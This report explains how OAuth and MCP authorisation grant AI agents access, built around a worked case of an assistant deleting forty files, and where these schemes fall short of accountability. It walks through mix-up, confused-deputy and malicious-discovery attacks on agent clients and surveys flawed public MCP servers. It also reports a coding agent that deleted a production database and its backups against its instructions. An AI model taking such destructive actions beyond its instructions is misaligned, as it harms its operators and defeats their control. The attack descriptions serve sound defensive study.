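# OAuth, MCP authorisation and token-based delegation for AI agents: what they provide and where they fall short of accountability

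## How OAuth gives software access, and what accountability asks of it

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one piece of software access to their account at another service without sharing the password. Connecting a calendar to a scheduling tool, or signing in to one site with an account from another, usually relies on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued OAuth 2.0, the version in general use, in October 2012. Its intended successor, OAuth 2.1, gathers later security advice into one document and removes features that proved insecure. It reached draft 16 in September 2026 and is not yet a standard.

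AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, mostly get access to mail, files and business systems through OAuth. OAuth determines whether a request is allowed. Accountability requires more than this, because a firm must also be able to establish who did what under whose authority, show it later, and end that authority. A firm can run OAuth correctly and still fall short on all three.

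### Access without the password

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains the idea with the example of a photo-printing service. Without OAuth, a user who wants prints of photos she keeps on a sharing site gives the printing service her password for that site. The service has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can reach everything in her account, and so can anyone who breaks into the service. If she changes her mind, she can only cut the service off by changing her password, which also cuts off every other application that relied on it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists much the same problems and adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can open unrelated accounts.

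Cutting off one application without disturbing the rest was therefore a goal from the beginning, but record-keeping was not. When the user and the printing service share a password, the photo site's logs can't show which of them acted, and neither list includes this problem.

OAuth gives the application its own credential and defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, normally the user. The client is the software that requests access. The resource server holds the data or tools and answers requests that carry a valid token. The authorisation server obtains the user's approval and issues the tokens. One company may run both servers, and one authorisation server may issue tokens for several resource servers.

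In the most common arrangement, the authorisation code flow, the parties go through these steps:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, along with the client's identifier, the permissions it wants and a return address.
2. The authorisation server logs the user in and normally asks whether she approves. The client never sees the password.
3. If she approves, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code, a string that works once and soon expires. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
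4. The client sends the code straight to the authorisation server and, if it has credentials of its own, proves its identity.
5. The authorisation server checks all this and replies with an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.

Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might see it. OAuth 2.1 also requires PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which stops an attacker who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The client credentials grant, by contrast, involves no user at the time of the request. The software presents its own credentials and gets a token for access that someone arranged beforehand.

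### What the client holds

The access token is the credential that the client sends with each request. In Hardt's sample response, it lasts an hour. When it expires, the client can present the refresh token to the authorisation server and receive a new access token without asking the user again. The client never sends the refresh token to the resource server. The authorisation server decides how long refresh tokens last, and Hardt and colleagues describe one possible rule in which a refresh token remains valid as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, an agent that runs daily could keep its access indefinitely after the user approves it once.

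Scope and audience limit what an access token can be used for. The scope is a list of labels for kinds of permitted access, such as reading files. OAuth defines no labels itself, so each authorisation server defines its own. The authorisation server may grant less than the client asked for, and it relies on the resource server to enforce the scope it grants. The audience is the service that should accept the token, and every other service should reject it.

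Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The identity consultant Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. Extensions can tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key too. Hardt and colleagues recommend but do not require these extensions.

The client ID is the string an authorisation server uses to identify a client. It represents the details the developer supplied at registration, such as an application name and a return address. It is not secret, so anyone can copy it, and both versions of the standard forbid using it alone as proof of identity. Hardt and colleagues treat whether and how an authorisation server verifies who operates a client as outside the specification. That gap is tolerable when the only aim is to let an approved request through, but it matters much more when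 someone later reads the client ID in a log and wants to know whose software it was.

### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), distinguishes agents from chatbots on the grounds that agents act on outside systems and decide what to do while the model is running. To the services it calls, an agent is just another OAuth client. But South points out that a conventional application acts on a button or a form, which leaves a fairly clear record of what the user wanted, while an agent may have to work out what the user has authorised from only a loosely worded sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

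The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its latest specification is dated 28 July 2026 and, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), is the first since the project came under the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes three components. The host is the AI application the user sees, and it manages the conversation, the language model and the user's consent. MCP clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. An MCP server is a program, on the same machine or elsewhere, that offers tools such as "list files" or "delete file". By design, the whole conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only what it needs for its task. The server can therefore log a call to delete a file, but usually not the instruction that led to it.

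The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page, in the same revision, defines the MCP server as an OAuth resource server and the MCP client as an OAuth client. Support for these authorisation rules is optional, and they cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A local server that communicates with its host through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead. A server that follows the rules must reject any token whose audience is another service.

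### Maria's folder

Maria, whose firm keeps its project files with an outside storage service, asks an AI assistant to tidy a shared project folder. The assistant calls an MCP server, which calls the storage service. Maria has approved the connection through her firm's authorisation server, and at 14:00 on 1 December 2026 that server issues an access token valid for one hour. At 14:05 forty files disappear from the folder. A colleague notices, and at 14:10 the firm withdraws the assistant's access.

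The token in this case is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed format that the IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)* defines. Decoded, and with the "https" prefix left off its two addresses, its contents look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "aud": "mcp.files.example",
  "client_id": "tidy-assistant",
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "iat": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796137200,
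  "jti": "9f3c71"
}
```

| Field | What the authorisation server asserts with it |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The firm's authorisation server issued this token. |
| sub (subject) | The token concerns user u-4821, the firm's identifier for Maria. |
| aud (audience) | The MCP server for files is the service that should accept it. |
| client_id | The client with the registered ID "tidy-assistant" requested it. |
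| scope | The client may read and change files; at this server, changing includes deleting. |
| iat, exp | The token dates from 14:00 and expires at 15:00 (UTC, in seconds since the start of 1970). |
| jti | This string identifies this one token. |

*JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) requires all of these fields except scope, which should appear if the client asked for one. The profile has no required field for the task, the model or the particular running copy of the assistant. The actor claim, an optional field from another standard, can name a party acting for the user, but this token doesn't include one.

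Even the subject field may not identify a person consistently. Bertocci advises operators of authorisation servers to consider privacy when choosing its value. If a deployment needs to prevent tracking across services, each service should receive a different identifier for the same person, and in the strictest case every token should carry a new one. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it makes tracing harder for anyone without access to the authorisation server's records.

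### Checking a token

When the assistant's request arrives, the MCP server can check a JWT without contacting the authorisation server. It verifies the signature with keys that the authorisation server publishes, confirms that the issuer is the expected one and that the server itself is the audience, and checks that the token has not expired, perhaps allowing a few minutes for clocks that disagree. It then applies the scope. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification, because the authorisation server applies the access policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server only has to validate what it receives.

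The drawback is that the token doesn't change when the policy does. After the withdrawal at 14:10, Maria's token still has a valid signature, the right audience and fifty minutes left. The exposure depends on the token's lifetime, which the authorisation server sets. Hardt and colleagues expect access tokens to be short-lived, to limit the damage from a leak. Yet Bertocci's sample token expires about 245 days after it is issued. The sample is an illustration, not a recommendation, but a resource server that followed the validation steps would accept such a token for the whole eight months.

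An opaque token, by contrast, is a string that means nothing to the service receiving it, so the service has to look it up. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines the usual method. The resource server sends the string to the authorisation server, which replies whether the token is active. If it is, the reply may include the same kinds of field as above. If it is not, the reply should give no reason, so the resource server cannot tell from it whether the token expired or the firm withdrew it. A resource server that looked up the token on every request would detect the 14:10 withdrawal at the next call. To reduce the number of lookups, Richer allows the resource server to store replies for a while, but it may then act on stale ones. A resource server can look up a JWT in the same way, so the token's format does not by itself determine how fresh the check is.

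### Three questions about 14:05

OAuth deals with authorisation, which establishes what someone may do. It requires the authorisation server to authenticate the user, meaning to establish who she is, but does not specify how. An application that needs to identify its user requires a further standard such as OpenID Connect. South notes that using an agent means authenticating both the user and the software that acts for her.

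Accountability concerns what happens after those checks. Most of the definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. One also lists the purposes of tracing, which include isolating faults, recovering after an incident and taking legal action. Those purposes need a record that outlasts the event. Under the definition of "Audit and Accountability" in Iteris' *Glossary of Security Categories*, organisations should therefore retain audit records as well as trace actions to individual users.

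Ending authority belongs with accountability, although that definition omits it and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) treats it under access control. A firm cannot say under whose authority a deletion at 14:20 was made unless it can say when that authority stopped. The NIST catalogue sets no universal figure for how quickly access must be withdrawn or how long records must be kept. It leaves each organisation to set both, as shown in myctrl.tools' *Revocation Of Access Authorizations* for withdrawal and The Art of Service's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention* for records.

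For Maria's folder, these demands raise three questions. The first is who deleted the files. Her token identifies Maria and an application, but it does not show whether she asked for the deletions, whether the assistant misread "tidy", or whether one running copy of it malfunctioned while others worked correctly. The folder is shared, so a colleague could also have deleted them. The storage service may have less information than the MCP server because it never receives this token. The MCP server calls it with another credential, and South reports that MCP had not fully standardised that step. Depending on the server's design, the storage log may show Maria's name or only that of the MCP server.

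A year after the deletions, the token will be long since invalid, and its identifier will be useful only if someone recorded it alongside them. The host held the conversation, the MCP server handled the calls, the storage service deleted the files and the authorisation server issued the token, and each may keep its logs for a different length of time. The July 2026 revision of MCP also removed the session identifier that could previously be sent with requests over HTTP, as noze reports, so grouping the forty calls into one piece of work requires some other label.

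The withdrawal may not take full effect at once. The firm can refuse new tokens from 14:10, but if the MCP server checks JWTs by itself, the old one works until 15:00 and perhaps a few minutes longer. If the server looks tokens up instead, how long the old one works depends on how long the server stores the replies. Neither limit applies to the MCP server's separate credential at the storage service, or to deletions already queued there.

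## MCP authorisation step by step, and how deployed servers carry it out

Maria's token came from a procedure that the MCP specification sets out in detail, and most of its steps defend against known attacks on OAuth. The revision of 28 July 2026 is the strictest so far, but many public servers fall well short of it. Researchers who surveyed these servers in 2026 found thousands that require no credentials. They also tested a group of servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

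### Finding the right authorisation server

Suppose that Maria's assistant has never contacted the MCP server for files. It sends its first request without a token, and the server refuses with the HTTP status code 401. The refusal tells the client where to look next (here, as before, without the "https" prefix):

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="mcp.files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
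  scope="files:read files:write"
```

The address leads to a short document called the protected resource metadata, in which the MCP server lists at least one authorisation server. If the header gives no address, the client tries standard locations on the same server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) page requires servers that support authorisation to provide this document. Without it, a client would have to guess where to get a token or rely on a manual setting. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, adds that an attacker could trick an agent into using the wrong authorisation server.

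The client then fetches a second document, from the authorisation server, which gives the addresses for approval and token requests and lists the supported features. The document also contains the server's issuer identifier, the same string that appears in the "iss" field of Maria's token. This identifier must be identical to the one the client used to work out the document's address, so the client must reject a document at attacker.example that lists honest.example as its issuer. This rule matters most later, when the client checks where an authorisation code came from.

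Discovery is risky because the client fetches addresses supplied by an unfamiliar server. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a malicious MCP server that lists addresses inside the client's network, such as the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials. It advises clients to block private address ranges and require HTTPS. A malicious server can also supply an "address" that is really a script or a shell command, so clients must accept only ordinary web addresses and never open them through a command shell.

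### Registering the client

The assistant also needs a client ID that this authorisation server accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page ranks the options. If a client has an ID that someone registered in advance, such as the "tidy-assistant" in Maria's token, it should use that first.

When the client and server have no earlier relationship, as is usual in MCP, the client should use a client ID metadata document. The client ID is the web address where the developer publishes this document, which lists the application's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside it exactly matches the web address, and accepts only the listed return addresses. This stops an attacker from using the application's ID to divert the authorisation code to another address.

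The older alternative is dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its details to a registration endpoint and immediately receives an ID. The July 2026 revision deprecates it. If none of these methods works, the client asks the user to type in the details.

A client that stores registered credentials must store them under the issuer that provided them, and must register again if the MCP server switches to another authorisation server. Otherwise, a change in the MCP server's metadata could make the client send one authorisation server's credentials to another. Client IDs based on metadata documents don't need this rule, since any authorisation server can look them up.

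Desktop applications remain a weak point because they usually receive the authorisation code at an address on the user's own machine, and a metadata document can't prove which program is listening there. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* page therefore requires authorisation servers to display the host name of the return address when asking the user for approval, and recommends an extra warning when that address is purely local.

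### Protecting the code on its way back

The assistant now opens Maria's browser at the authorisation server with a request like this one:

```
response_type=code
client_id=tidy-assistant
redirect_uri=127.0.0.1:3000/callback
scope=files:read files:write
resource=mcp.files.example
state=k7Qz2mP9
code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
code_challenge_method=S256
```

The last two lines are for PKCE. The client generates a random secret, the verifier, and first sends only its hash, the challenge. When the client redeems the code, it sends the verifier, and the authorisation server checks that its hash matches the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't redeem it without the verifier, which can't practically be recovered from the hash. S256 is the hashing method. The older "plain" method sends the verifier itself in the first request,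 so it fails if an attacker can read that request. An MCP client must confirm from the metadata that the authorisation server supports PKCE, and must stop if it doesn't.

The state value is a random string that the client expects to get back with the code. It prevents an attacker from inserting their own response into Maria's session. The specification only recommends using it. In these documents, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason, and MUST marks a requirement.

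The July 2026 revision adds a strict rule about the issuer to counter mix-up attacks. Suppose Maria has connected her assistant to a second MCP server, and an attacker runs the authorisation server behind it. When the assistant starts a login there, the attacker's server redirects her browser to her firm's real authorisation server, using the assistant's client ID, which is not secret. Maria sees a familiar page and approves. The firm's server returns a code to the assistant, but the assistant has recorded this login as belonging to the attacker's server, so it sends the code there. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the assistant sends the PKCE verifier along with the code.

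Under the new rule, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the response includes an issuer, the client compares the two character by character and discards the response if they differ. In the example, the response contains the firm's identifier and the record contains the attacker's, so the client discards the response and the attacker doesn't get the code. This check depends on the record being correct. If the client had accepted metadata from attacker.example that listed the firm's identifier as the issuer, the two would match and the attacker would still get the code. The matching rule in the discovery step prevents this.

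A gap remains because authorisation servers are recommended, but not required, to name themselves in the response. If a server advertises that it does so and then omits its name, the client must reject the response. If it neither advertises the feature nor sends a name, the client proceeds without checking which server responded. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

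### Tying the token to one server

The assistant sends the code and the verifier to the authorisation server and receives its token. Both this request and the earlier authorisation request must include the resource parameter, which names the MCP server the token is meant for. An authorisation server that supports the parameter copies that name into the token's audience field.

The need for a token audience is clearest in a firm that runs ten MCP servers behind one authorisation server. If the tokens carried no audience, whoever controlled the least trustworthy server could take a token that an assistant sent there and use it at the other nine. Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity vendor WSO2, considers this audience confusion the most common exploit in production.

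The parameter only works if the MCP server checks the token's audience on every request and answers a mismatch with another 401. Some authorisation servers ignore the parameter. Clients must still send it, but the MCP server then needs another way to confirm that the token was meant for it. The MCP server must never forward the token to the storage service. If a valid token lacks a scope that a request needs, the server returns a 403, and the client can ask the user for wider permission.

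### The limits of the specification, and its history

Because authorisation is optional, a server that lets anyone on the internet delete files can still conform to MCP.

Local servers, which use standard input and output (STDIO), are also outside the scheme. They involve no authorisation server, audience or approval page, and they run with the same privileges as the client that started them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) suggests that local servers may make up most MCP deployments. If so, the procedure above governs only a minority of deployments.

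Servers that follow every rule still accept bearer tokens. A thief who copies one from the client's storage, or from a server's cache or log, can send requests that look legitimate, and in Maria's case the log would attribute them to her and her assistant. To limit this risk, the specification states that authorisation servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens, but it sets no specific lifetime. For public clients, meaning software such as desktop applications that can't keep a secret, the authorisation server MUST replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

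MCP's authorisation rules accumulated quickly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the revisions up to November 2025 in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page lists the latest ones.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
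| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for HTTP connections, with PKCE; dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Protected resource metadata, resource parameter, audience validation |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents preferred to dynamic registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Issuer check on responses; stored credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated |

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that nothing in the July revision is new to OAuth. The revision spells out how established practice applies when one client deals with many servers, which may each use a different authorisation server. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration, which is now deprecated, will remain a permitted fallback until late July 2027 at the earliest.

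### The confused deputy

Many MCP servers are proxies whose tools work on somebody else's service, as Maria's MCP server works on the storage service. The proxy is an OAuth client of that service. This makes a confused-deputy attack possible, in which an outsider gets a program to use its own authority on the outsider's behalf.

According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, four conditions must hold at once. The proxy uses the same fixed client ID at the storage service for every assistant. It lets new MCP clients register themselves. The storage service's authorisation server leaves a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, to avoid asking again. The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client.

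Maria connects her assistant and approves the proxy at the storage service, which sets the cookie. A week later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and sends Maria a link that starts an authorisation request for that client. When she clicks it, the proxy redirects her browser to the storage service, whose authorisation server finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the approval page. The proxy then issues its own authorisation code and sends it to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can reach Maria's files through the proxy. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and has the verifier.

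An investigator who checked the storage service would find that Maria had approved the access. But she had approved access by the proxy, and nobody had asked her which clients could use the proxy in her name.

The remedy is per-client consent. Before it sends the browser onwards, the proxy must check whether the user has approved this particular client ID. If she hasn't, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access it wants at the storage service and the return address. If the proxy remembers her answer in a cookie, the cookie must name the client, since a general record of consent would recreate the problem. The proxy must also wait for her approval before setting the cookie or session that ties the browser to the request, because otherwise an attacker could construct a request that bypasses the page.

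The guidance warns that proxies remain exposed if they still support dynamic registration, which is deprecated. Proxies that move to metadata documents would still need the consent page, since an attacker can publish a metadata document too.

### Approval by the firm instead of the employee

In the ordinary flow, each employee approves each MCP server separately. This works badly in firms, according to Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP. New staff have to connect services one by one, security teams can't enforce a common policy, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* announces an optional extension, stable since June 2026, that moves approval to the firm's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in to their work applications.

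The extension relies on a special token, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant or ID-JAG. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define it. If Maria's assistant needed an MCP server run by an outside design company, the exchange would go like this:

1. Maria signs in to the assistant through her firm's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is that is meant for the assistant alone.
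2. The assistant returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to the design company's authorisation server, naming the access it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this same client. It then applies the administrator's rules, for instance on whether Maria's group may use the design tool, and may approve less than the assistant requested.
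4. The identity provider sends back the ID-JAG, a signed JWT that names Maria, the client and the one authorisation server that should accept it. In the draft's sample response it is valid for 300 seconds.
5. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the design company's authorisation server and authenticates itself there.
6. That server verifies the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token, which the assistant then uses at the MCP server in the normal way.

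Two of the design company's checks prevent misuse of the grant. The company's authorisation server must be the grant's only audience, so nobody can redeem a grant there that was addressed to another company. The client presenting the grant must also be the one named in it, so a thief would need the assistant's credentials as well as the grant.

Maria signs in once and never sees an approval page for the design tool, because an administrator has decided her access. This benefits employees and gives the firm one place to see and change who may use what. Carleton promises "one auditable trail across every connector". However, the identity provider takes no part in the tool calls, so its own records can show which grants it issued and to whom, but not what an agent did with them.

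The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page also says that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all MCP clients. In the design that Parecki and colleagues describe, the identity provider can immediately refuse new grants, which the assistant has to keep requesting because the outside authorisation server SHOULD NOT issue a refresh token. But the outside server issues the access token and sets its lifetime, which is 86,400 seconds (24 hours) in the draft's example. Unless that server cancels the token early, the assistant could keep using it until it expires, even after the employee's access is revoked.

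The MCP extension is stable, but the definition of the ID-JAG is not yet an IETF standard. The version of 21 May 2026 is a working draft, the fourth revision since the IETF's OAuth group adopted it. By June, Okta had become the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic had built it into Claude and Microsoft into Visual Studio Code. Carleton lists seven server operators that had also adopted the extension, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

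### What researchers found on public servers

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed survey of how operators of remote MCP servers handle authentication. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that replied correctly, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one false match.

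| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication, the largest group, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Static keys give users no standard way to log in and approve a particular client, so a server that relies on them skips the whole procedure described above.

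The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers, about 5%, in depth. They needed servers on which they could register a client automatically, so they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration. From these they removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 7 that answered without user interaction and 573 that were untestable, including 316 behind strict company access controls. This selection limits what the results can show, because all 119 servers use the registration method that MCP has since deprecated, and the sample leaves out servers with tighter access controls, which may well be more secure.

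The team connected to each server with Visual Studio Code's Copilot, recorded the traffic and ran a detection tool that also sent altered requests. The tool raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. Every server had at least one flaw. They sorted the flaws into nine types:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
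| PKCE downgrade | The authorisation server accepts requests without PKCE or with the "plain" method | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| Open redirect | The authorisation server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Blind client trust | The authorisation server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | The MCP server demands PKCE from clients but omits it when it calls another service | 12 |
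| Nested context pollution | The MCP server stores a return address in a value that an attacker can alter | 7 |
| Code replay | The authorisation server accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| Weak state | The state value is missing, fixed or easy to guess | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total the researchers give, so the individual figures may be slightly off.

Every server had at least one flaw, largely because of the one in the first row. Dynamic registration exists to let unknown clients sign up, so a server that accepts whatever return address they supply is using it almost as designed. The attack also requires a victim to open the attacker's link and approve the request. But on 72 of the servers, the approval page omitted the return address, which might have been the victim's only warning. The team obtained nine CVE IDs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities),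 seven of them for this flaw.

The PKCE result is harder to discount. The specification requires clients to use PKCE, but that achieves little if the authorisation server doesn't enforce it. On one server for managing documents and projects, an attacker could create an authorisation link with the PKCE parameters removed and a different return address. If a user approved the request, the code went to the attacker, who could redeem it without a verifier. The genuine client took no part in this exchange, so its compliance couldn't prevent the attack.

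The proxy arrangement is also common, with 81 of the 119 servers sending users to another service for a second authorisation. Half of these kept their routing information inside the state value. On seven servers, an attacker could change that information and have the code from a genuine approval sent to the attacker's address.

Ordinary OAuth services do badly in such tests too. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 OAuth providers. PKCE downgrade attacks worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68% of the MCP servers in the newer study. MCP seems to have made an existing weakness worse, though the samples are too different for a precise comparison. Zhou and colleagues blame the pace of change. MCP went from no authentication requirement to a full OAuth framework in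 about a year, and many developers seem to have built just enough for clients to connect.

None of the nine flaw types covers audience validation by the MCP server or the issuer check by the client, so the study can't show how often one MCP server accepts a token issued for another. It also predates the July 2026 revision.

Padilla ran a newer survey between 15 and 24 July 2026, days before that revision appeared. It drew on eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 live servers. Of the 414 that Padilla tested in depth, 91.8% had no OAuth. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% with OAuth in the earlier study, because the two studies measured different populations. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening exchange without credentials, and set aside those that replied with an authentication error, so the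 survey mostly excluded servers that enforce OAuth from the first request. Some of the servers without OAuth used API keys or fixed tokens instead. In the only round that counted servers whose tools needed no credential, Padilla found 106 among 464, or 23%.

Some of these servers offered dangerous tools. Across the 640, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions indicated that they run operating-system commands. Padilla traces the problem to MCP's origins as a protocol for local use, where the operating system keeps other users out. Developers who later put servers on the internet got no authentication unless they added it. Padilla wants the standard software kits to turn on OAuth by default.

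Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had gone three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary deployments. Padilla therefore points out that a server's network address does not reliably identify it. If an agent had acted through one of the 193, an investigator who checked the address in the agent's log three days later would not have found the server there.

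## Scope and consent: what was permitted and what was intended

An MCP server with none of these flaws could still have deleted Maria's forty files. Her token was genuine and had the right audience, and its scope, "files:write", includes deletion at that server. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, presents this as the normal arrangement in MCP. The token links a client, a user's consent and a set of scopes, and the server carries out a tool call if the token is valid, without checking whether the user wanted that particular action.

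### Where scope, consent and intent come apart

A scope is a label for a kind of permitted access. Consent is a person's approval of a grant, based on what the approval page shows at that moment. Intent is what the person wanted done, including limits she assumed but never stated. If Maria wanted the old drafts moved to an archive folder, deleting them was within the scope she had consented to but outside her intent. A user may also want something the scope excludes, and people often avoid this by granting more access than they need at the start.

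A scope can't express Maria's intent because it covers a class of actions. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which includes the values, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A bank that uses OAuth scopes can ask a customer only whether the agent may make transfers. The bank doesn't learn what amount or recipient the customer intended, or that the customer wanted just one payment. Likewise, "files:write" covers every kind of change to every file that Maria's account can reach through that server.

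The developer of a conventional application decides in advance what each button does, but Maria's assistant chose its steps after reading the folder. The list of forty files did not exist when she approved the connection, so she could not have checked it, however careful she was.

The host, the application in which the assistant runs, may ask for consent again before each tool call. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MCP specification requires hosts to do this but that the protocol can't enforce it. Many hosts offer "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". "Always Allow" covers every later call to the tool, whatever values the agent passes to it. A user who chooses it for a search tool so that the agent can find a price list has also allowed the tool to search her home directory. Some hosts can limit the rule to one project, but this only determines when the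 rule applies, so the tool can still reach files outside the project.

An agent may be able to take an action that its instructions explicitly prohibit if its credential permits it. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations. The credential allowed the deletion, and no system enforced the instruction.

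### How permissions accumulate

In MCP's step-up flow, a client asks the user for wider permission only when a call needs it, which is meant to keep the first grant small. According to the Model Context Protocol, the client should then request the scopes it requested before along with the newly required ones. A server may list only what the current call needs, so a client that requested just the new scope could lose the old ones.

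Suppose Maria's assistant has to prepare a folder for an outside designer, and the server has a separate scope for sharing:

| Time | Next step | Scope the server demands | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | List the files | files:read | files:read |
| 09:20 | Rename them | files:write | files:read, files:write |
| 11:00 | Send the designer a link | files:share | files:read, files:write, files:share |

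After 11:00 the assistant only has to write a summary, for which "files:read" would be enough, but its token also lets it delete files and share them with outsiders. Maria had a good reason for each approval, but she never considered the combination, which is more dangerous than any single permission because an agent that can both read private files and send them out can leak them.

The flow has no step for giving a scope back. A client can request a token with fewer permissions when it refreshes, but the user's earlier authorisation stays unchanged, as Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *RFC 9396*, an OAuth extension for detailed requests. The union also includes scopes the client requested but didn't get, so a permission that Maria refused at 09:20 could reappear in the request at 11:00. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also describes servers that accumulate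 permissions over time by requesting scopes for new features and keeping the scopes of features they have dropped.

A client's first request for access can already be too broad. If the server's refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this rule because a general-purpose client can't determine which scopes it needs, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. But it also warns servers against publishing every scope they have, because a thief who steals the resulting token can use all of them, and against using one all-purpose scope, because that hides what the user wanted from each operation. Requesting every published scope is therefore safe only if the server's operator has kept the list short.

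Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that extra authority lapse by default. An agent would hold a small baseline of authority and lease anything further for a limited time, drawing on a budget set by the agent's owner. In the example, the right to share would expire soon after the assistant had sent the link. This is a design proposal, and they leave open how well it would work in practice.

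### Consent fatigue

Step-up gives users more chances to refuse, but it also means more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

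A more informative test used dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 937, according to the website Hyrax, which reported Anthropic's figures. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the comparison when it made automated review the default for most of its plans. The prompts were also for commands in a coding tool, and people may read an OAuth approval page more carefully because they see it less often. Still, an approval late in a long session is weak evidence that the user wanted the action.

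### When the employer approves

Enterprise-managed authorisation, in which the firm's identity provider approves access, removes most OAuth approval pages. This may well improve decisions about access, because a security specialist who reviews a server once can examine its scopes more closely than an employee in the middle of a task.

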